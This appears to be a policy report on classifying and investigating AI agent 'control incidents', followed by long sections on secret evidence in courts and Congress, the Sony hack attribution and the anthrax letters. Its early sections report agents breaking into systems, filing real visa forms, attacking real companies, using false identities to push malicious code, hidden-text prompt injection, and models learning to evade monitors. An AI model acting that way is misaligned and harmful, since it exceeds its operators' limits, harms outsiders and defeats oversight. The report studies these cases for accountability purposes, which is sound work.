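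The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break limits set by its operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed it. The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read) or a backdoored model (one that somebody has secretly altered to misbehave), even if the operator knew nothing about the action.

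They also separate control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident can happen without hacking, for example if an agent makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery.

The agencies haven't published rulings on particular cases. The table applies their definition to several real events and two invented ones.

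| Event | Who directed the action? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody | Yes |
| Anthropic's agents file visa applications on a real government site | Nobody; the task was to fill out a practice form | Yes, if 20 incomplete forms are "significant" |
| Claude models attack real companies during tests | The operator ordered an attack, but not on those companies | Probably |
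| Hackers use Claude to spy on about 30 organizations | The hackers | No |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent open a power company's breakers | Whoever planted the text | No |
| A confused colleague asks an agent to delete its owner's files, and it does | Someone who is neither the operator nor an adversary | Apparently yes |

Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents by giving them a hacking challenge and internet access. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. It had disabled some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

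The confused colleague is also a realistic problem. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to cause trouble for agents that had their own email accounts and computers. In some cases the agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and an innocent stranger could make the same requests. Under the definition, the result seems to count as uninstructed, even though somebody gave an instruction.

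A bigger difficulty is that investigators often can't apply the definition during an incident. If the power company's agent read 4,000 web pages before it opened the breakers, any of them could have contained a hidden command. Until somebody checks the pages, the blackout might be a control incident or an attack by a foreign state. The model's developer has a reason to look hard for a hidden command, because finding one would make the developer look more like a victim. An attacker would prefer that investigators miss the command and blame the model.

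TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticizes the agencies for leaving injected commands out of the definition. That omission is defensible because ordinary cybersecurity rules already cover injected commands. The article's complaint about victims is stronger. It notes that the document is aimed at laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outsider. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal breach 84 days after it happened, and the practices contain little to help victims who have not been told.

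### Where the reports go

The agencies ask companies to first make any reports the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. According to National Law Review, companies should then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it damaged.

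The classification therefore affects which agencies learn about an incident. All of these agencies would receive information about the Hugging Face attack. If an agent made an unauthorized payment without breaking into anything, the only report might be a voluntary one to NIST and the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a finding that nobody directed the agent could bring the case to a military intelligence agency without anyone accusing a foreign country.

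The two offices aren't equally strong. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that NIST's center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The NSA is probably better placed to analyze a difficult report and to keep the information. But these practices don't let it demand a report, so it has gained a possible source of information without gaining a new power.

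NIST may make the distinction between attacks and unprompted failures more permanent. According to MeriTalk, the agency plans to revise its main incident response guide and is considering separate parts for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It has set no deadline.

### Keeping the evidence

A company that blames its model for an incident should be able to give investigators the model. The practices call for developers to preserve the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) as far as an investigation needs them. Developers should also keep the test environment, network logs, and records of any actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected. Rejected actions can show that an agent had been trying to get out for days before it succeeded.

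The logs should have reliable timestamps, resist tampering, and contain enough detail to reconstruct the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. People should verify the important facts, and any AI model that helps them should come from a different family than the one under investigation. METR's inspectors at OpenAI did not meet that last standard because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

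Records matter more after an AI incident than after an ordinary software failure, because a model may behave differently when somebody repeats the test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems participants raised at a NIST workshop. If an agent opens the breakers once but not in the next 50 trials, the original log may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

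The agencies also warn that if a developer penalizes a model during training each time a monitor catches it breaking out, the model might learn to evade the monitor. They therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behavior nor make it harder to detect.

These are sensible requests, but a company can ignore them without penalty. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A plaintiff could then use a missing log as evidence of carelessness. The same article advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to protect legal privilege. A developer that follows both the agencies' requests and its lawyers' advice may therefore keep excellent records but try to withhold some of its analysis from court.

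### Who stops an agent that is still running

The practices leave the emergency work to the operator, which should shut down the affected agents automatically, cancel any passwords they obtained, remove hidden channels they could use to return, and pause similar agents. This works as long as the agents run on machines the operator controls.

If a model has copied itself to a stranger's server, the ordinary federal response rules apply, because they depend on an incident's effects and not its cause. The FBI would investigate and CISA would help the victims. The FBI would normally need a warrant to seize the server, based on probable cause that somebody had committed a crime, and an intrusion that nobody intended may not be a crime. A judge would probably still approve the warrant in the first hours, when agents couldn't rule out a human culprit. The legal basis would weaken as evidence grew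 that the model had acted alone.

Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. They noted that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent, since it can have access to several other services.

### The visa applications and the Super Intelligence Force

Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason for mandatory reporting, although they involved no break-in. The State Department could probably have settled the matter with Anthropic directly, but the new task force made it an early test of how companies report incidents.

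Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the leaders besides Clayton as Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its recommendations are due on February 12, 2027. Stan reports that it also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. The warning its leaders sent to AI companies that week also covered "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Michael's reporting system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.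 CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national reporting standards at the November 12 meeting.

The task force has a lead role, but no statute lets it compel a report. Companies may cooperate anyway because they want government contracts or fear stricter rules. In that case, Clayton and Michael could gain regular access to information about the industry before Congress votes on anything.

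### CISA's missing seat

CISA already helps victims of cyber incidents and receives many of their reports, yet none of the task force's four leaders comes from the agency. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted CISA's absence the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA has advisers in ten regional offices for that kind of work.

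CISA does have some part in AI policy. It helped write the October practices, and *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes CISA and the NSA as leading that effort. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a strategy in which CISA says it will lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including superintelligence. But an agency's description of its own role is weak evidence, and this one came out less than two weeks after the task force, which had no leader from CISA, adopted its charter.

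A staff shortage may partly explain the omission. CISA had still not recovered from its 2025 staff losses, according to figures from a November hearing cited in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. About 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK, and the agency still had only an acting director. But the administration made most of those cuts, and its hostility to CISA's past work on misinformation could explain both the cuts and the missing seat, whoever was to blame for the summer's incidents.

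### Why security officials?

One possible reading of these events is that security agencies tend to take charge of incidents that have no human culprit. Police have no suspect, and a court can do little until somebody sues. An agent that nobody directed may then look like a threat to monitor, which is what intelligence agencies do. The known facts are consistent with this reading. An intelligence chief leads the task force, a Pentagon official is designing the reporting system, and the NSA is one of two offices that receive voluntary reports.

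The dates fit less well, because NIST and the NSA were both working on AI security before anyone blamed a model for the summer's break-ins. NIST held its workshop on May 14, two months before the Hugging Face attack, because the administration had told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to work on AI incidents. The NSA opened its AI Security Center, apparently the same office under an older name, in 2023.

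The task force also deals with attacks that people direct. Its November meeting was largely about AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure, whether or not a human was behind them. If security officials had become involved because there was no culprit, we would expect them to step back when a criminal gang was responsible, but there is no sign that they do.

Clayton's career offers another explanation. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. When he calls the government "the cop on the beat", he sounds more like a financial regulator than a spy chief. Trump may have wanted Clayton for the job and given little thought to which agency he ran. Michael used to be an executive at Uber, and Kupor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so neither is a career security official.

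Politics probably also mattered. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), a CNN report, says that anger over data centers was shaking up races in the midterm elections, then a month away. Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". A task force that reported to his chief of staff let him respond to public concern without writing new rules. CNN also says that he put outpacing China and protecting the economic gains from AI ahead of those concerns. Intelligence agencies follow China's progress closely, so their director would be a reasonable choice even if no AI agent had escaped from a test.

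Ferguson's seat is evidence against the drift theory too. The FTC is a civilian regulator, it was already investigating the AI industry, and it has the legal power to demand documents. A president who saw runaway agents purely as a security problem would have had little reason to include the FTC's chairman. But the seat also brings an independent investigation closer to the White House, so it doesn't prove that the FTC has gained influence.

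After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, TSA had an emergency power that fit the problem. No agency had a similar power over an AI agent that nobody had directed, so Trump could choose who took charge. This suggests that a finding that blames the model may first strengthen the White House, and then whichever agency the president trusts.

The February recommendations will be a better test. If the task force asks Congress to require reports to the NSA or the Pentagon, and Congress agrees, security agencies will have a power that remains after Clayton leaves. If the reports go to CISA, NIST or the FTC instead, his appointment will look more like a personnel choice than a change in which institutions govern AI.

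## Secret evidence before courts and legislatures

When an intelligence agency decides who was behind an attack, it usually keeps much of its evidence secret. A company or government that disputes the finding may have to argue against documents it can't read. American judges seldom order the executive branch to reveal such documents, and members of Congress who have read them usually can't say in public what they contain.

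### Why agencies withhold the evidence

Agencies want to protect their informants, their collection techniques, and their access to an adversary's computers. Such access is valuable and easy to lose. In January 2018, Dutch journalists reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and had watched visitors to the group's office through a hacked security camera. Attribution evidence is rarely stronger than that, but if Dutch officials had published a picture from the camera at the time, the hackers would have disconnected it.

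Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose officials blame a company because stolen files passed through one of its servers. If the company knew which server was involved and when, it might be able to show that somebody had hijacked that server that week. Without those details it can only deny the charge, which a guilty company would also do.

Guilty governments exploit the secrecy too. Kuehn and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin complaining in 2021 that Russia's accusers had never produced "any kind of evidence or proof". This was untrue, since US prosecutors had already published detailed indictments of Russian officers. But Kuehn and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence, combined with low confidence, is a fair reason to criticize an attribution.

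### Reynolds, Egan and the travel ban

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, which the justices had not read. Under the ruling, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and then claim the privilege, and the judge must find a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the circumstances already show that danger, the judge shouldn't insist on seeing the evidence.

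The Air Force later declassified the report, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. It described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005.

When the privilege applies, the case continues without the evidence, or ends if the court cannot try it fairly. A company that sued over a false accusation of helping foreign hackers could therefore lose without any court deciding whether the accusation was true.

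Courts also defer to the executive branch's judgment. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not review whether the denial was justified. It added that courts are traditionally reluctant to interfere in national security matters unless Congress tells them to. Government lawyers now quote that remark in cases that don't involve clearances.

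In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. President Trump had based them on a worldwide security review, but the government didn't publish the resulting report. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the report was only 17 pages long. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a report's length is a poor measure of its substance, and that judges can't replace the president's predictions about security with their own.

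In both cases the government was making a prediction, the Navy about whether a worker could be trusted and Trump about which travelers might be dangerous. An attribution is instead a claim about something that has already happened, and courts decide such claims every day. A judge could reasonably defer less to the claim that China attacked a power company last Tuesday than to the claim that it might attack again. But officials usually make both claims together and may rely on the same secret evidence for each.

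### The unclassified part of the file

The best protection for an accused company comes from *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a dispute over wind farms. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. A committee of federal officials that reviews foreign investments (CFIUS) decided that the purchase threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in the Anthropic case, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process.

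Ralls had been able to present its own evidence to the committee, but the court said it "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (quoted by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, 2014). The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. National Law Review notes that the right doesn't extend to classified or privileged material. The ruling still had a practical effect. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government then handed over a large amount of evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents.

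Suppose the Treasury freezes an American company's money because it believes the company rented servers to Chinese spies who attacked an electric utility. The Treasury's file contains 12 documents, but only three are unclassified: a business registration, an invoice and a news article. Under *Ralls*, the company could probably read and answer those three. The emergency powers act lets the government show the other nine to the judge alone. If the main evidence is an intercepted phone call, the company may never learn that the call exists.

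Even a judge who reads all 12 won't decide the case from scratch. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) explains that the Treasury needs only a "reasonable basis" for sanctions, and that courts overturn its decisions only if they are arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Hackers abroad seldom challenge sanctions in American courts. Foreign governments have even less protection, because the same appeals court has held that a foreign state isn't a "person" entitled to due process.

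### How the Supreme Court treated the TikTok file

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law that forced a sale of TikTok. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see. The Court said in a footnote that it had decided the case on the public record, "without reference to the classified evidence".

Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look for a fair way to handle it. According to SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case*, he noted at the hearing that other countries often let opposing lawyers see such evidence. Britain, for example, uses security-cleared "special advocates", who represent the excluded party but generally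 can't discuss the secret material with that party.

The footnote does less for openness than it appears to, because the government could win without its secret evidence. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand TikTok users' data, since China had better ways to spy. The Court answered that the government's fear was a reasonable inference even if China had never used TikTok that way, and it gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect. Congress didn't have to prove that anyone had done anything to TikTok's users, so the public record about China's laws and past data collection was enough.

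After an AI attack, a court would find it harder to decide a case without classified evidence. If the president blamed China for a particular intrusion, general evidence about Chinese law wouldn't show who had started the agent. A court that excluded the classified file might have almost nothing left to support the president's finding. It would then have to read the file in private, rule against the government, or defer to the president without seeing the evidence.

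Judges sometimes have to guess who carried out an attack. After hackers stole millions of federal workers' records from the Office of Personnel Management, the victims' right to sue depended partly on whether they faced a risk of identity theft. Eichensehr notes that the appeals court in Washington found the risk sufficient in 2019, although a security firm had blamed China. A dissenting judge, she notes, thought the hackers were more likely to be foreign spies, who would have little use for the workers' credit cards.

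### Criminal trials

Prosecutors can't convict somebody with evidence the defense never sees. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge holds a closed hearing to decide which secrets the defendant needs for a fair trial. The government can offer a summary, or admit the relevant fact, if that would serve the defense about as well. If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general refuses to disclose the secret, the judge can dismiss the affected charges or the whole case.

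Prosecutors sometimes drop a case to keep a technique secret, even without using that act. In 2017 they dropped charges against Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington State accused of possessing child abuse material. The FBI had identified him by hacking visitors to a hidden website, and a judge had excluded the evidence because the bureau wouldn't show the defense all of its hacking code.

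The rule protects defendants who appear in court, which foreign intelligence officers almost never do. To indict an officer, prosecutors need only show a grand jury probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The indictment may still be useful to outsiders because it often gives more detail than a press statement. But Eichensehr notes that the International Court of Justice has given little weight to indictments, because they contain only one side's allegations.

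### What Congress knew about Iraq

Legislators can sometimes read secret evidence that a judge never sees. In October 2002, days before Congress voted on war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies gave it a classified estimate of more than 90 pages. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. The estimate also included dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and from the Energy Department, which doubted that some aluminum tubes were meant for enriching uranium.

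Members of Congress could read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq in secure rooms. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary, according to aides who kept the copies. The aides may have missed some readers, and other members had attended briefings. But the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorize war, so most senators who voted for it probably hadn't read the dissents in full.

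The public version, a 25-page paper, dropped many of the caveats and didn't identify the agencies that disagreed. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had read the classified version and thought the public one was misleading. He couldn't publish the missing parts, so he pressed the CIA to declassify more, and the agency released a few passages shortly before the vote. Graham voted against the war. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and in 2004 his former committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported.

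Eichensehr quotes a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that defines "high confidence" in attribution as evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". That sounds like the test for a criminal conviction, but no judge or jury checks whether the analysts have met it.

A member of Congress who hears a doubtful finding in a closed briefing can say publicly, "I've seen the evidence and I'm not convinced," but usually can't explain why. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their chamber can still punish them, and agencies may stop sharing information with them. Both intelligence committees have procedures for publishing secrets over a president's objection, though they seldom use them.

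Briefings given to the fewest legislators are the least useful. Malik and colleagues describe how a president can initially limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few members briefed on a secret surveillance program. In 2003 he wrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, and kept a copy in a safe, saying that he couldn't fully evaluate the program because he wasn't allowed to consult staff or lawyers.

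Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyberweapon. The committee could then question the technical staff who reviewed the weapon, because keeping up a false story under questioning is harder than writing a misleading memo. Congress could use the same method to check a finding that a foreign army was behind an AI attack. The researchers know of no direct test of the idea, and in their survey of six countries, at most one committee could lawfully receive such a notice today.

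### Sony Pictures and North Korea

On November 24, 2014, employees of Sony Pictures found threats on their computer screens. Hackers had stolen emails and unreleased films and erased many of the company's machines. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On December 19, the FBI blamed the North Korean government.

At first, the FBI made public only the evidence in its press release. According to Eichensehr, the release cited code, encryption and data-deletion methods similar to those in earlier North Korean attacks, and an overlap in the servers the hackers used. The FBI said it couldn't share everything because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

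Several experts weren't persuaded. Bruce Schneier called the evidence "tenuous". Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, pointed out that it showed only a resemblance to earlier attacks, and that another country could have imitated North Korea. Norse, a security company, told the FBI that it had evidence pointing to a Sony insider. The FBI stood by its finding, and on January 7, 2015, its director, James Comey, added that the hackers' mistakes had revealed internet addresses used only by North Korea.

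By then President Obama had already signed an order, on January 2, allowing new sanctions against North Korea, and the Treasury had sanctioned ten people and three organizations the same day. In February, while some outsiders still doubted the finding, the White House announced a new office for the intelligence agencies, the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Officials cited the Sony attack as an example of why they needed it.

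Later evidence supported the government. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier, which explained the officials' confidence and their silence. In 2016 a group of security companies led by Novetta connected the Sony malware to a long series of other attacks, which made an angry employee an unlikely culprit. In 2018 prosecutors published a complaint of more than 170 pages against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the Sony hack, the WannaCry attack and a theft from Bangladesh's central bank. The complaint drew on about 100 search warrants for email and social media accounts. North Korea denies involvement, and no court has tried the charges.

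The doubters were probably wrong about the culprit, but they had good reasons to ask for more evidence. The Olympic Destroyer attackers later copied North Korean code in the way Goldsmith had feared. The secret evidence about Sony seems to have been sound, but much of the secret evidence about Iraq wasn't, and the public had no good way to tell the difference at the time.

### A standard for public accusations

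Eichensehr proposes that international law require a government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack to release enough evidence for others to check the claim, either by repeating the analysis or by combining the evidence with their own information. She compares the amount of evidence needed to the civil standard of "more likely than not". More serious accusations could require more, but every public accusation would have to meet this minimum.

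Her model is a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant, which blamed a Chinese army unit for years of spying and included technical details that other companies could test. To meet this standard in December 2014, the FBI would have had to publish something like the internet addresses and malware samples that it only described.

Governments object that this would expose their sources. Eichensehr replies that private firms often produce detailed attributions without any secret sources, and that a government can stay silent if it can't publish enough. The complaint against Park supports her argument, since much of its evidence came from email providers rather than spies. But prosecutors needed more than three years to assemble it, while Obama wanted to respond within weeks.

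The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands say that international law doesn't oblige them to publish their evidence. They often publish some anyway, but call it a policy choice. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it consistently and believe the law requires it, so calling publication a choice prevents it from becoming a legal duty.

Published technical details can also mislead. In December 2016, US agencies issued GRIZZLY STEPPE, a report on Russian hacking that Kuehn and colleagues cite as an example of faulty work. A Vermont electric utility searched its computers for the internet addresses listed in the report and found a match on one laptop. The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US power grid, then had to correct the story. The laptop wasn't connected to the grid, and ordinary users might visit the address.

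A bigger gap is that the proposed rule covers only public accusations. A president could make the finding that section 1642 requires and send Cyber Command into a foreign network without publishing anything.

### An independent body

Others would rather have an international organization make the findings. Eichensehr compares three proposals, which differ mainly in whether governments may take part.

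| Proposal | Members | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | Governments | Agree on who was responsible, hear the accused state's defense and rule on damages |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Analyze attacks and publish some of its findings |
| RAND, 2017, with Microsoft funding | Companies, academics and policy experts, but no governments | Investigate and publish findings free of government influence |

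An international investigative body could help small countries and companies that can't afford their own investigators. But governments that joined might block findings that embarrassed them, and without governments the body would lack the intercepted messages that sometimes settle a case. China and its allies would be unlikely to accept its authority. It might also be slow. In June 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, nearly four months before the US government did. If everyone had waited for an international body, voters might not have heard the accusation before the election.

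Eichensehr therefore wants any new body to work alongside governments and private firms, so that they can check one another. Competition helped in the Sony case because Norse's challenge, though probably wrong, added to the pressure on the FBI to say more.

### When a company has the records

Many of the decisive records about an AI incident belong to the developer, which makes a finding easier to contest in some ways. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. OpenAI's own transcripts don't become state secrets just because they describe a break-in. Congress can subpoena a company's records and publish them without an intelligence agency's permission.

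A developer can still claim that its records contain trade secrets or legal advice, but courts have better ways to handle trade secrets. A judge can let the other side's lawyers and experts examine a transcript but forbid them to share it with a competitor. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, Hugging Face's experts could probably test OpenAI's account in a way that TikTok's lawyers couldn't test the government's.

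But a company's unclassified records can be just as hard for the public to check as an agency's secrets. When Anthropic blamed China for the GTG-1002 campaign, it chose not to publish more evidence, though no classification rule prevented it from doing so. Nobody had the legal right to appeal its finding the way Ralls appealed the president's order.

Government secrecy can also end a private lawsuit. Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, was sued for allegedly helping the CIA fly prisoners to places where they were tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit after the government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege. The same could happen if the power company sued an AI developer for carelessness and the NSA had told the developer that Chinese spies hijacked the agent. If the government didn't let the developer use that information, a judge might dismiss the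 case because the developer couldn't defend itself fairly, and the power company would lose because of a finding it had never seen.

A court could test a claim that OpenAI had been careless by reading the company's logs and questioning its engineers. A developer's records are less useful for proving that a foreign state such as China was involved, because they identify an account but not the government behind it. The court would probably need evidence that only the intelligence agencies have, and those agencies might gain money or authority if the court believed them.

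## The 2001 anthrax letters and the cost of a wrong attribution

The FBI took almost seven years to conclude who mailed anthrax to senators and news organizations in 2001, and no court ever tested its conclusion. The US government took less than a tenth of that time to blame Russia for NotPetya. During the anthrax investigation, suspicion moved from al-Qaeda and Iraq to one American scientist and then to another, while Congress funded a large new system of laboratories, vaccines and research. If the FBI was right, the government paid for many more laboratories of the kind that the anthrax came from.

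### The letters

Someone mailed the first letters on September 17 or 18, 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, and two more in early October. The letters went to NBC News, the New York Post, and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another probably went to American Media, a tabloid publisher in Florida. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least 22 infections. Five people died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. One contaminated mail center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

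The notes carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", which suggested that al-Qaeda had sent them. If the FBI's later finding is correct, this was a false flag that required little more than a photocopied note.

The bacteria appeared to come from a laboratory because they belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and had never found in nature again. Investigators eventually identified 15 American and three foreign laboratories that had the strain. No laboratory was known to keep it as a dry powder, so the mailer must have dried it.

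### The clay that pointed to Iraq

In late October, news reports gave people reason to suspect a government. Weiss (2001), in *Bigger anthrax threat*, cited sources who believed that only three nations could make the additive in the Daschle letter: the United States, the former Soviet Union and Iraq. On October 26, ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, a clay, and called it a trademark of Saddam Hussein's weapons program.

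The spores contained no bentonite. The White House had said so shortly before ABC's broadcast, and ABC mentioned the denial that night. CNN's *Fleischer Debunks Report that Anthrax is Iraqi in Origin* (2001) reports that three days later the press secretary, Ari Fleischer, explained that the Army's laboratory had found no aluminum, which bentonite contains. Whitehair's *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown* reports that Fleischer had also said a microbiologist with a doctorate could have made the powder.

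People still disagree about how the mistake happened. Salon's *The unresolved story of ABC News' false Saddam-anthrax reports* (2007) argues that ABC's sources invented the bentonite finding to build a case against Iraq, and that ABC never corrected it. ABC's reporter, Brian Ross, told Adweek that his sources were government scientists, some of them retired, who had mistaken a brown substance for bentonite under a microscope before a chemical test ruled it out. "Never corrected" is too strong, because Ross told viewers on November 1 that the White House said further analysis had excluded bentonite, but he didn't tell them that his own sources had changed their minds.

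Peter Jahrling, an Army scientist, plausibly made an honest mistake when he said publicly in late 2001 that somebody had treated the anthrax spores to make them a better weapon. He withdrew the claim in 2008, after more sensitive tests showed that the spores had taken up the silicon found in them naturally as they grew.

The Weekly Standard was still using the original report in April 2002, after the correction, to argue that Iraq might be responsible. Richard Cohen, a Washington Post columnist, wrote in 2004 that he had linked Saddam Hussein to the anthrax and that this was part of why he supported the invasion. We can't tell from his account how many Americans made the same connection. The administration never formally blamed Iraq for the letters, and its overstated intelligence about Iraqi weapons did much more to justify the war. But the letters made that intelligence more frightening.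 Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the United Nations in February 2003 that less than a teaspoon of dry anthrax had shut down the Senate.

### The pursuit of Steven Hatfill

The FBI was leaning toward an American suspect much earlier than one would guess from the public argument about Iraq. In November 2001 it published a profile of the likely attacker as a lone man with some scientific skill. Within four months of the attacks, eight people had given the bureau the name of Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, from 1997 to 1999.

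The evidence against him looked striking, but each fact turned out to have an innocent explanation. He had access to the Ames strain while he worked there. He had commissioned a report on sending anthrax through the mail, but biodefense specialists often wrote such scenarios for training. He had also refilled a prescription for Cipro, an anthrax drug, two days before each mailing, but he was taking it for a stubborn sinus and bronchial infection.

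Investigators did preliminary checks on 1,040 people, and a search that wide will turn up coincidences. If only one innocent researcher in 500 had a record as suspicious as Hatfill's, investigators should still expect to find about two among 1,040 innocent people. His record was therefore a good reason to investigate him further, but only weak evidence that he was guilty.

Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill a "person of interest" in August 2002. Louisiana State University fired him the next month, after the Justice Department told it not to use him on projects the department funded. Hatfill sued over leaks to reporters, and in 2008 the judge said there was "not a scintilla of evidence" that he was involved.

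The Department of Justice's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs* (2008) announced a settlement with Hatfill on June 27. He would receive $2.825 million in cash and an annuity of $150,000 a year, with no admission of liability. ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million* reports that the annuity cost $3 million and runs for 20 years, and that FBI officials wouldn't say that day whether the settlement cleared him. Prosecutors formally cleared him six weeks later, after they had concluded that someone else was responsible.

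### The flask at Fort Detrick

The new suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same Army laboratory. The case against him began with genetic evidence. When scientists grew spores from the letters, some colonies looked unusual and carried particular mutations. The FBI paid for tests for four of these mutations and ran them on more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories around the world. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to RMR-1029, a flask of spores that Ivins had created in 1997 and looked after.

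Investigators ruled out Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was stored, then worked through the people who had. Ivins had spent unusual late hours alone in the laboratory before each mailing and couldn't explain them. He had also sent the FBI questionable samples from the flask. The department suggested that he acted because his vaccine program was failing and an attack might save it. After the letters, the program was "suddenly rejuvenated".

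Ivins died on July 29, 2008, after an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The FBI named him as the sole culprit in August, and the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010.

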